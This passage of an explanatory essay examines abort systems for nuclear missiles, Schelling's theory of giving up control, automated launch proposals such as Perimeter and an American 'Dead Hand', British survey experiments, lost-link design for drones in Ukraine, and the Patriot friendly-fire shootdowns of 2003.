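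Sam Nunn, the former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, took the proposal to a wider public in 2001, when he suggested that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles (Cole, 2001, *Strategic Weapons*). He worried about a launch by a renegade colonel or terrorists, and thought the devices would protect each country more cheaply and effectively than missile defences. But a self-destruct device, unlike a missile shield, depends on the cooperation of the country that launched the missile, and terrorists who had taken over a base might also have its codes.

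In 2024, Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, revived the idea of letting a president abort a nuclear missile in flight. They want the Pentagon to include this in the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III. A one-way radio link would carry the abort order at any point in the flight except during re-entry, when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio waves for most of the final minute. Even at 50 binary digits per second, the rate of a GPS satellite's navigation message, a 128-digit code would take less than three seconds to send, and it would be practically impossible to guess. They would load the codes into the missile immediately before launch to give a spy much less time to steal them, although a control centre would still need copies.

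Their account of what happens next is weaker. They say the missile could destroy itself on the way up, fly off into outer space, or disarm its warhead later in the flight. But an ICBM's engines bring it to roughly 7 km a second, and it needs 11 km a second to escape the earth, so a missile diverted toward space would come down somewhere else. If the warhead disarmed itself without any visible sign, the target government would be in the position that Frankel warned about in 1990, watching an attack without knowing it had been called off.

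Allen and Levin blame officials for underestimating how well modern engineers can protect missile hardware and software. Codes have improved since SAC made its choice, but so have attackers. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes a 2013 finding by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that the military could not defend with confidence against the most sophisticated cyberattacks, and that most systems connected with the nuclear forces had not been fully assessed. An abort receiver would give intruders one more way in. But the finding also supports the case for aborts, because an intruder might cause a false alarm or a launch, and an abort would then be the last remedy.

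Costlow would focus on stopping bad launches before they start. He points out that any launch centre connected to a silo can send an order inhibiting a launch, that crews use manual locks and safing pins, and that the Air Force studies how insiders might get round these measures. Von Hippel replied that he was writing about a president who orders a launch in error, which none of these safeguards would prevent. An abort system could in principle reverse such an order, but having one may also make the president more willing to give it.

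Von Hippel would remove the temptation by scrapping the land-based missiles. The United States has about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, which an attacker cannot find and destroy in a first strike, and their crews could wait until explosions had shown whether an attack was real. Karas looked for a compromise in measures that would slow down launches, such as removing warheads from missiles, but found none that convincingly met his criteria, partly because two rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. An abort system avoids that race because the missiles stay ready to launch. On submarines, where nobody needs to launch in a hurry, its remaining use would be to stop an unauthorised or accidental launch, but Frankel met the strongest resistance to installing it there.

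## Does giving up control make a threat more believable?

The engineers who proposed abort systems thought it was dangerous for a government to be unable to stop its own missiles. Some deterrence theorists think that losing control can also be useful, because a threat is more believable when the government making it cannot back out. The economist Schelling (1980) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The argument is now the main theoretical reason to expect that some state might let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

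### Schelling's argument

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be ruinous. Suppose a nuclear power warns its rival that it will launch if the rival sends troops to defend an ally, and the rival sends them. Launching would now bring retaliation that destroys the threatener's own country, so its leader would do better to do nothing, and the rival can work this out in advance. In a 1959 lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) said that threats were usually implausible for this reason, and that the threatener's problem was to make them plausible enough.

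A leader's reluctance to carry out a threat matters only while the leader still has a choice. If the punishment will happen regardless of what the leader wants at the time, the rival gains nothing by guessing whether the leader will back down. So a government can sometimes gain leverage by giving up control, as long as the rival learns of it in time and can still comply.

The usual illustration is chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already treated the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi as parts of one subject. Say that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point and the other gains 1, that nobody gains if both swerve, and that a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who thinks the other will go straight with probability p can expect:

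going straight: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100

swerving: −p

Swerving is better for a driver once the probability p that the other driver won't swerve exceeds 1%. One driver can raise the other's estimate of p far above that by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other sees it. If the other driver doesn't see it, or has just thrown out a wheel too, they crash.

Since such a small probability is enough, a government can threaten a risk of war instead of the certainty of one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows is not convincing, but he may be if he starts to rock the boat. The companion should give in when:

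probability of disaster × cost of disaster > value of refusing

In a hypothetical example, a government that would lose 100 in a war and 2 by backing down should back down once the risk of war exceeds 2%. The government making the threat runs the same risk. If it would also lose 100 in a war but hopes to gain 5, it can accept a risk of up to 5%, so a risk between 2% and 5% should work. If it hopes to gain only 1, it can accept a risk of at most 1%, which is too small to make its rival back down. Giving up control therefore helps a government only if it cares more about the prize than its rival does, or can mislead the rival about this.

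Schelling's ideal device was a black box containing a roulette wheel and a detonator that would certainly start a total war. Its owner shows the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, at known odds, until they comply, and that nobody can stop it before then. The odds have to be low because the wheel keeps spinning while the Russians are complying. If a withdrawal takes ten days, a 1% daily chance of war adds up to:

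1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

At 10% a day, the total chance of war is about 65%, so there would probably be a war even if the Russians gave in at once. Schelling also suggested that a more automatic box might be safer, because the Russians would have less reason to hold out hoping that its owner would lose his nerve.

Governments have no such box, but they can create a similar risk by committing troops, introducing new weapons or taking on headstrong allies. Announcing that they were 2% ready for war yesterday and are 7% ready today does not work. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope on which a climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the rival roped to him. He thought the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon succeeded because it was risky.

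### Automatic launch and unstoppable missiles

A government can let a machine decide whether to launch, or it can build missiles that nobody can stop after launch. People often confuse the two because both seem to remove human control. The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) combines them. It triggers itself if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, and nobody can stop it.

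The steering-wheel argument supports automating the decision to fire. A machine set to fire if a rival crosses a line removes the rival's doubt that the threat will be carried out before the rival chooses whether to cross. A missile that cannot be recalled does not remove that doubt, because a person must still order the launch after the rival has crossed. As Frankel saw, it may even increase the doubt, since a leader who cannot call the missiles back has more reason to hesitate before launching them.

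Missiles that the launching side cannot stop in flight do help a threatener in some ways. The rival cannot bargain for an abort after launch, and the leader cannot override an automatic launch system by destroying the missiles it has fired.

The ability to disarm missiles after launch matters most when the launches are themselves the threat. Schelling imagined a European country that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary and sends one nuclear missile a day over the Soviet Union, each carrying a device that may detonate it at random. If the country could disarm the missiles by radio, the Soviets might wait for it to do so rather than withdraw.

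| | Nobody can stop the missiles | The leader can abort them |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides to launch** | Today's ICBMs: the rival may doubt that the leader would give the order | Frankel's proposal: the leader may launch more readily, but the rival may expect an abort |
| **A machine decides to launch** | Doomsday machine: the leader's reluctance no longer matters | Automatic launch with an abort system: the rival may expect the leader to intervene |

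### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building a doomsday machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain that once someone activated the system, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

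Accounts differ on whether anyone in the bunker had a real decision to make. According to *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, an article on the military news site TWZ, a 1993 *New York Times* story described a system that would act by itself once officials had switched it on. If it detected an attack on Moscow and a break in communications, it would signal special rockets to launch.

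The journalist David Hoffman gave a different account in a 2009 book, in which three duty officers in a bunker would have to decide whether to launch the rockets. The rockets would then fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) cite the same book for the claim that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Both descriptions could be right if officers made the decision and the rockets then carried it out. TWZ considers a semi-automatic system more likely but notes that few details are public. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved.

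In Hoffman's version, Perimeter gave a Soviet leader an alternative to launch on warning. A leader who could not tell whether an alarm was real could switch on the system and leave the decision to the officers. This could make a crisis safer, because if the alarm was false, there would be no explosion and the officers would have no reason to fire.

Perimeter did little to make Soviet threats more credible, because Moscow did not advertise it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*).

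The United States has had backup ways to launch its missiles but no automatic trigger. From 1963 until the early 1990s it kept rockets that could broadcast a launch code over the missile fields, but someone had to decide to fire them. Minuteman crews still have to answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't, TWZ explains, the system cuts them off and launches only if it receives a valid code from elsewhere, such as a command aircraft.

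### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin feared that new Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. A submarine-launched missile arrives in about 15 minutes, half the time an ICBM takes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six.

They considered three responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles near its rivals to shorten their decision time too, hoping to push them into arms control.

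Their fourth option was an AI system. The president would choose in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack, and software would detect an attack, select the approved response and order the launch. They did not insist on this option, and admitted that AI had failed many times.

The proposed system would assess an incoming attack itself, so, as Field points out, it might not wait for a nuclear explosion. The false alarm of September 1983 would not have triggered a launch under Perimeter's rules, because no bomb had gone off, but the American system might have fired. The system also has a different purpose from Schelling's black box. Lowther and McGiffin worried that the United States might be unable to retaliate in time, whereas Schelling's threatener can carry out its threat but would rather not.

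In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that little had changed. Over long distances, the Russian hypersonic glider Avangard is slower than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives more warning. Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. A cruise missile fired from near the coast could surprise Washington, but Soviet submarines had posed that danger for decades.

He also doubted that software could understand what was happening in a war. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but that program always has the position of every stone. In a crisis, an enemy would feed the sensors false data and, once fighting began, attack them.

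Horowitz, who later ran the experiments below with Schwartz, raised two more problems in an interview with Field. No country has attacked another with nuclear missiles, so engineers would have to train the software entirely on simulated attacks. People also tend to defer to machines. In one study, pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they trusted one without it and afterwards remembered evidence that had not existed.

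O'Brien's argument is weakest on cruise missiles aimed at Washington, because a danger can be serious even if it isn't new. But submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so the United States would only need someone left alive with the authority to order them to fire. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed instructions for submarine captains, all of which are simpler than teaching a computer to recognise a nuclear war.

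### Three experiments on British citizens and MPs

No state is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys to test whether automation makes such threats more believable. Their scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, which Britain is bound to defend as a fellow NATO member. In it, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

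The September 2023 survey randomly assigned 800 British citizens to one of two scenarios. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft, with a computer making the final decision. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated scenario they also confirmed that the system was on.

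People who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to cross it, with about 20% strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using them.

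Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the sentences about who had the final say exaggerated the contrast, so they removed them for a survey of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also slightly less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In October 2024 they put the same versions to 117 MPs. Because the group was small, each MP read both, in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if the machine did. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated.

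| Survey | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Yes | Slightly, but not significantly |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No (0.6 points, not significant) | Yes, by about nine points |

Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the figure depends on reducing a seven-point scale to support or no support. On the full scale, automation moved the average by 0.18 points. Every MP had first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, and going from that warning to an explicit threat moved the average by 0.39 points. So a leader could have achieved much of the effect on these MPs by making the threat explicit, without automating it.

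The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make the public feel more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these in the 2023 survey. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed opinion close to its limits.

### What the surveys can show about a crisis

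Random assignment gives good evidence that the wording caused the differences among the citizens, but it does not show how a government would behave. Most MPs would not take part in the decision, and those who did would have intelligence reports, could consult allies and could make threats of their own. A prime minister might also fear appearing weak or worry about what Russia would demand next.

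The answers also fit Schelling's argument less well than the headline numbers suggest. Backing down makes sense only if it reduces the risk, so the rule above should use the extra chance of nuclear war that comes from crossing the line. The MPs were also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. Subtracting those estimates gives the extra risk:

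Putin decides: 38.5% − 26.3% = 12.2 points

machine decides: 39.1% − 28.2% = 10.9 points

On these figures, automation gave the MPs slightly less reason to back down, but the difference is too small to mean much. Among the citizens surveyed in 2023, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points, about as much as it raised that of a deliberate response. They saw Russia as more dangerous whether or not Britain gave in.

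Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates for an automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them an easier excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but neither requires the threat to be more credible.

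Fear of accidents could still help the threatener if giving in would get the machine switched off, just as giving in would stop Schelling's roulette wheel. In the surveys, the threatener did not offer to switch the machine off in return.

### Would anyone believe that the machine was on?

A driver in a game of chicken can show that the steering wheel is gone, but a government cannot easily show that its software will launch missiles without permission. Proving that nobody has kept a secret override would be harder still. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that states would be very unlikely to share the code, for fear of revealing weaknesses. If automation brings leverage, states also have a reason to falsely claim to have automated their launch systems.

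They think that rivals might believe the claim anyway in some circumstances. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals may seem more willing to rely on a computer. Public statements put a leader's reputation at stake, and spies may find supporting evidence. They also argue that a rival doesn't need to be certain, which is true, but doubt weakens the effect. If people thought there was a 30% chance that the system was real, and their fear rose in proportion, the 12.3-point rise would shrink to:

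0.30 × 12.3 ≈ 3.7 points

The surveys avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies vouch for the system. A real government would probably receive a less definite report, and some of its advisers would say Putin was bluffing.

### Aggressors, accidents and reluctant leaders

Even a machine that makes a threat believable would not necessarily preserve peace. Schelling observed that deterring is usually easier than compelling. A driver who parks across a road leaves others to decide whether to collide, but a driver who wants the parked car moved must threaten to hit it. An aggressor can gain the parked driver's advantage by seizing territory quickly. In the Estonian scenario, Russia has already invaded, so NATO has to advance across the line.

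Past attempts at nuclear blackmail have often failed. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose research Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought back. However, neither Pakistan nor any other blackmailer had automated its threat. If automation does make threats more credible, it could help an aggressor as much as a defender, and if both adopted it, neither could back down.

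A permanent automatic threat also carries a lasting risk of accidents. Suppose a launch system has a 0.1% chance each day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. The chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 3% over a 30-day crisis and about 31% over a year. Schelling's box was supposed to stop once the rival complied, but a system meant to deter has to stay on for as long as the threat is needed.

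A rival that fears a mistaken launch might attack instead of giving in. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated the "critical risk", the probability of being attacked at which striking first looks better than waiting:

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck first)

Suppose a rival values peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. The critical risk, meaning the chance of being attacked above which striking first is the better choice, is 60%, so the rival will probably wait. If a first strike could destroy most of its enemy's missiles, the value of striking first might rise to −10, and the critical risk would fall to 10%. An automatic launch system increases the rival's fear of an attack, but if it guarantees retaliation, it also makes striking first worse for the rival. It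 could therefore calm or worsen a crisis. A system like Perimeter, if officers really made the decision after a nuclear explosion, would guarantee retaliation with less risk of a mistaken launch than a system that acted on a warning.

Leaders may be unwilling to take these risks. In Hoffman's account, even the Soviet Union left the final decision to officers. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, though Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch. They think the most tempted would be a state that fears losing its leadership to a sudden strike, or one that is losing a conventional war. A rival would also be most likely to believe such a state's claim that it had automated its launch. But a state that is losing a war may have damaged sensors and broken communications,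 so its automatic system would be more likely to launch by mistake.

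## Can an operator really stop a weapon after launch?

Schelling argued that someone making a threat can gain from being unable to stop. Most commanders want to be able to stop a weapon, which is one reason armed forces pay for data links on missiles and drones. A successful abort on a test range shows that the equipment works, but in combat the link must also survive, and the operator must notice that something is wrong and act while there is still time.

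### Four conditions for a successful abort

Suppose a weapon is heading for something it should not hit. The chance of stopping it is:

P(link works) × P(enough time) × P(operator notices) × P(operator acts)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them is correct even when the conditions affect one another. With invented but comfortable-looking figures of 90%, 80%, 70% and 90%, the result is:

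0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

The operator fails to stop the weapon more than half the time, even though each condition looks likely to be met on its own. The next table applies the same calculation to four kinds of weapon, again with invented figures.

| Weapon | Link works | Enough time | Operator notices | Operator acts | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile on a long flight | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% | 43% |
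| Air defence missile fired in automatic mode | 99% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 12% |
| Radio-controlled drone near jammers | 40% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 23% |
| The same drone on a cable | 95% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 55% |

A better link would barely help the air defence crew, whose chance of stopping the weapon would stay at 12% even if the link never failed. Training or displays that made them twice as likely to notice the error would raise that chance to 24%. The drone pilot, by contrast, would gain most from a link that survives jamming.

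### Jamming, interception and delay

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a weapon is listening to. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a weak transmitter close to the weapon can drown out a strong one far away. If the operator is 20 km from a drone and the jammer is 1 km from it, and both use similar antennas, the jammer matches the operator's signal with this fraction of the power:

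(1 ÷ 20)² = 1/400

Defenders usually put jammers near whatever they are protecting. A drone's link is therefore likely to fail during the last part of its flight, when the operator has the best view of the target and the most reason to call off the attack.

An enemy can also listen to the link. Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the transmission itself, so the enemy may be able to locate the operator and attack. A more skilled enemy may try to send false commands. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Kvertus, writes that Russia keeps changing its control frequencies and adding protection against injected commands. Russia therefore probably thinks that Ukraine could inject them.

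Delay matters less for an abort than people often assume. If the link runs through a satellite 36,000 km up, the video travels to the satellite and down to the operator, and the command returns the same way:

4 × 36,000 km ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.48 seconds

A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 120 metres during a delay of 0.48 seconds, which could make it hard to steer into a moving lorry but would rarely prevent an abort. People take much longer to respond. If the operator needs two minutes to get a commander's approval, the missile flies another 30 km.

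Some engagements are too short for an operator to intervene, even with a communications link. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105 bomb, whose 40 submunitions strike within seconds of their release. Supervising them would take 40 operators, each watching one submunition. CNAS warns that a rule requiring supervision of every weapon could push commanders back to unguided bombs, which would do more harm to bystanders.

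### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones on both sides in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target by watching a video feed. Their radio links made them vulnerable to jamming. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an interview with a Ukrainian drone trainer, describes how operators look for brief gaps in the jamming.

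Russia began using drones on fibre-optic cables in large numbers in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into its Kursk region. Each drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine supplied its troops there along a single road, and the drones made it so dangerous that they helped force a withdrawal in March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*.

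Ukraine then copied the idea. Within months its armed forces had approved more than 80 Ukrainian-designed models, one of which can fly about 40 km. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that cable drones had risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones the National Guard used. Ranges have kept growing. Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Russia had begun to deploy versions reaching 50 km in late 2025, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*.

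Looking back on 2025, Filimonov wrote that cables had not replaced radio. They cost more, add weight, snag on obstacles and make drones harder to manoeuvre in towns. These drawbacks are real, although his company sells equipment for use against radio-controlled drones and so benefits if they stay in use. The National Guard's figure comes from one force in 2026 and doesn't contradict him.

Cost has become another obstacle. Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái* reports a statement by Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. Chinese suppliers raised the price of fibre in early 2026 from $4 or $5 per km to $20, and sometimes $30. The fibre for a 35 km flight went from about $160 to:

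35 km × $20 = $700

A terminal for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet network, costs about $414, so Babenko thinks it makes more sense for long flights. But a satellite link depends on a network the army does not own. *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that Ukraine was shooting down more of Russia's jet-powered drones, but that Starlink disruptions threatened this progress.

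The other way to get around jamming is to have the drone fly the last part of its route without the operator. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software on the drone tracks the target and steers towards it after the signal fades. If the software takes over when the drone is 500 metres from the target and flying at 25 metres a second, nobody can stop it for the last 20 seconds. The drones used in Operation Spiderweb had a similar fallback for lost signals.

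Removing the operator from the whole flight is harder. Filimonov wrote that in 2025 developers were testing drones that find and strike targets by themselves, but nobody was mass-producing them. This fits the Ukrainian account of Russia's V2U if Russia had built only a few. The number of drones may lead both sides to automate more of the flight. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to make more than 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 20,000 a day. Each needs a pilot's attention for its whole flight unless software does some of the work.

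Many long-range drones have a separate weakness because they navigate by satellite positioning signals, which Ukraine also jams. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Geran drones can now navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. This makes them more likely to reach their targets but gives their operators no way to call them back.

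Russia has also added data links to some drones that previously flew without them. Ukrainians found cameras, antennas and modems in the wreckage of Shahed drones, the Iranian-designed type that Russia calls Geran. The drones fly in a chain and relay data to and from the operator. Filimonov says that Russia has used this to hit moving trains. Russia added the links to hit targets that a fixed course would miss, but they also give operators a way to abort attacks.

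Fibre-optic cables and onboard guidance both defeat jamming. A cable gives the pilot a clear picture and full control until impact, whereas the operator cannot control a drone that guides itself. Copying the guidance software onto another drone costs almost nothing, but each new cabled drone needs its own spool of fibre. If fibre stays expensive, onboard guidance will be the cheaper way to defeat jamming, even though the operator loses control.

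Defenders are automating too. They can't jam drones controlled by cable, so Ukraine has given more than ten units a gun turret that automatically detects and tracks incoming drones and calculates their paths. According to Forsal.pl, the operator only has to press a button to authorise the shot. The operator still decides whether to fire but has little time to do so.

### Redirecting a Tomahawk

Under better conditions, a link lets operators redirect a missile in flight, as it does with the American Tomahawk cruise missile. Block IV, which entered the fleet in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. Its operators can switch it to any of 15 targets stored before launch or send it to any GPS coordinates, according to *Tomahawk*, a page by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. It can also circle over an area and send back pictures from its camera. The newer Block V also accepts updates in flight.

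Aerospace Testing International describes a test in which the destroyer USS Gridley launched a Tomahawk off California. The missile photographed a target area, sent the picture to fleet headquarters and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island test range, and the missile dived onto that point.

Operators who can redirect a missile to any coordinates can abort a strike by sending it into the sea. When the US Navy accepted the Tactical Tomahawk, it emphasised other benefits. In DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, the programme manager praised the "targeting flexibility" the missile gave commanders, who could make it wait for more valuable targets.

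A Tomahawk spends much of its flight far from the jammers around its target, and a fleet fires few enough that operators can give each one some attention. Each Block V missile costs about $3.64 million, so a satellite radio adds little to the price. The operators still depend on their network, and Defense Update reports that testers subjected the shipboard control system to cyber attacks because the connection could be a vulnerability. The test near California also provides little evidence of how well the link would survive an enemy's attempts to break it.

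### What a weapon does when the link fails

Designers must decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact. The US directive on autonomous weapons gives only general guidance. As CNAS quotes it, a weapon should end its attack or seek further operator input if it cannot finish the engagement in the time its commander intended. A weapon without a working link can't seek input, which leaves designers with four main options.

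| Behaviour | Cost to the mission | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | None | Nobody can cancel the attack if circumstances change |
| Circle and wait for contact | Uses fuel and gives defenders more time to shoot | The target area may change while the weapon waits |
| Return to base | Requires fuel for the journey back | A live warhead flies over friendly troops, who may mistake it for an enemy weapon |
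| Disarm or destroy itself | Loses the weapon and lets the enemy defeat it by jamming | Wreckage falls on whatever is below, and the enemy may recover the parts |

Suppose an army launches 100 drones, the enemy jams 40 of them, and 5% of the targets have become invalid since launch. If the jammed drones continue, about two of them attack an invalid target. If they disarm themselves, the army avoids those two strikes but gives up 38 valid ones, or 19 for each mistake it prevents. It might accept that over a city, but probably not over a front line with no civilians.

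The enemy can also adapt by jamming all 100 drones once it learns that they disarm themselves when they lose contact. If a drone continues its attack without contact, jamming doesn't stop it and prevents the owner from calling it off, so an enemy that understood this might choose not to jam the link.

Circling helps if the jamming is patchy. If a drone has a 30% chance of regaining contact on each circuit, its chance after three circuits is:

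1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The remaining third would still need another instruction. Returning to base works for reusable aircraft, but a drone with a range of 100 km that must be able to return can only attack targets within 50 km, and a cruise missile cannot land.

A designer can also make the instruction for lost contact depend on the stage of the flight. A drone might disarm itself if it loses contact before the operator has confirmed a target, and continue if it loses contact afterwards. The enemy could still defeat the drone by jamming it early, but it would not attack anything that a person had never seen. The remaining risk is that the situation changes after the confirmation, and a shorter final run reduces that risk.

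### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A reliable communication link does not guarantee that operators will make good decisions. The American Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only with an operator's approval, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Patriot crews could therefore intervene before and after launch during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

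The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. Aircraft carry a transponder that identifies them as friendly when a radar queries it, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a power failure that its crew could not see. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer used very broad criteria to recognise missiles that home in on radars, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

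The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the British account, people launched the missile, so requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the Tornado.

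Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported. The pilot fired on the radar, believing it belonged to the enemy.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, locked onto a US Navy F-18 instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

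An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias. He doubted that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft, and an operator who sees a ballistic missile on the screen has no reason to abort.

The numbers help to explain why the crews trusted the computer. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, but the nine missiles and two aircraft together made 11 engagements, so the share of mistaken engagements was:

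2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

A crew that always accepted the computer's judgment would have been right nine times out of 11, and halting engagements on a vague suspicion might have let a ballistic missile through. An operator who feels uneasy may therefore still do nothing.

The board recommended more operator control. Hawley agreed that crews needed more training and should learn to question the system, but he thought it was often unreasonable to expect people to supervise automation reliably. A general had described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also noted that the army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, in which automatic mode had seemed to work well.

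After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so this tighter control effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at Patriot units. Hawley still favoured automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators.

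More recent systems still have this problem. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Do trained officers trust algorithms too much?

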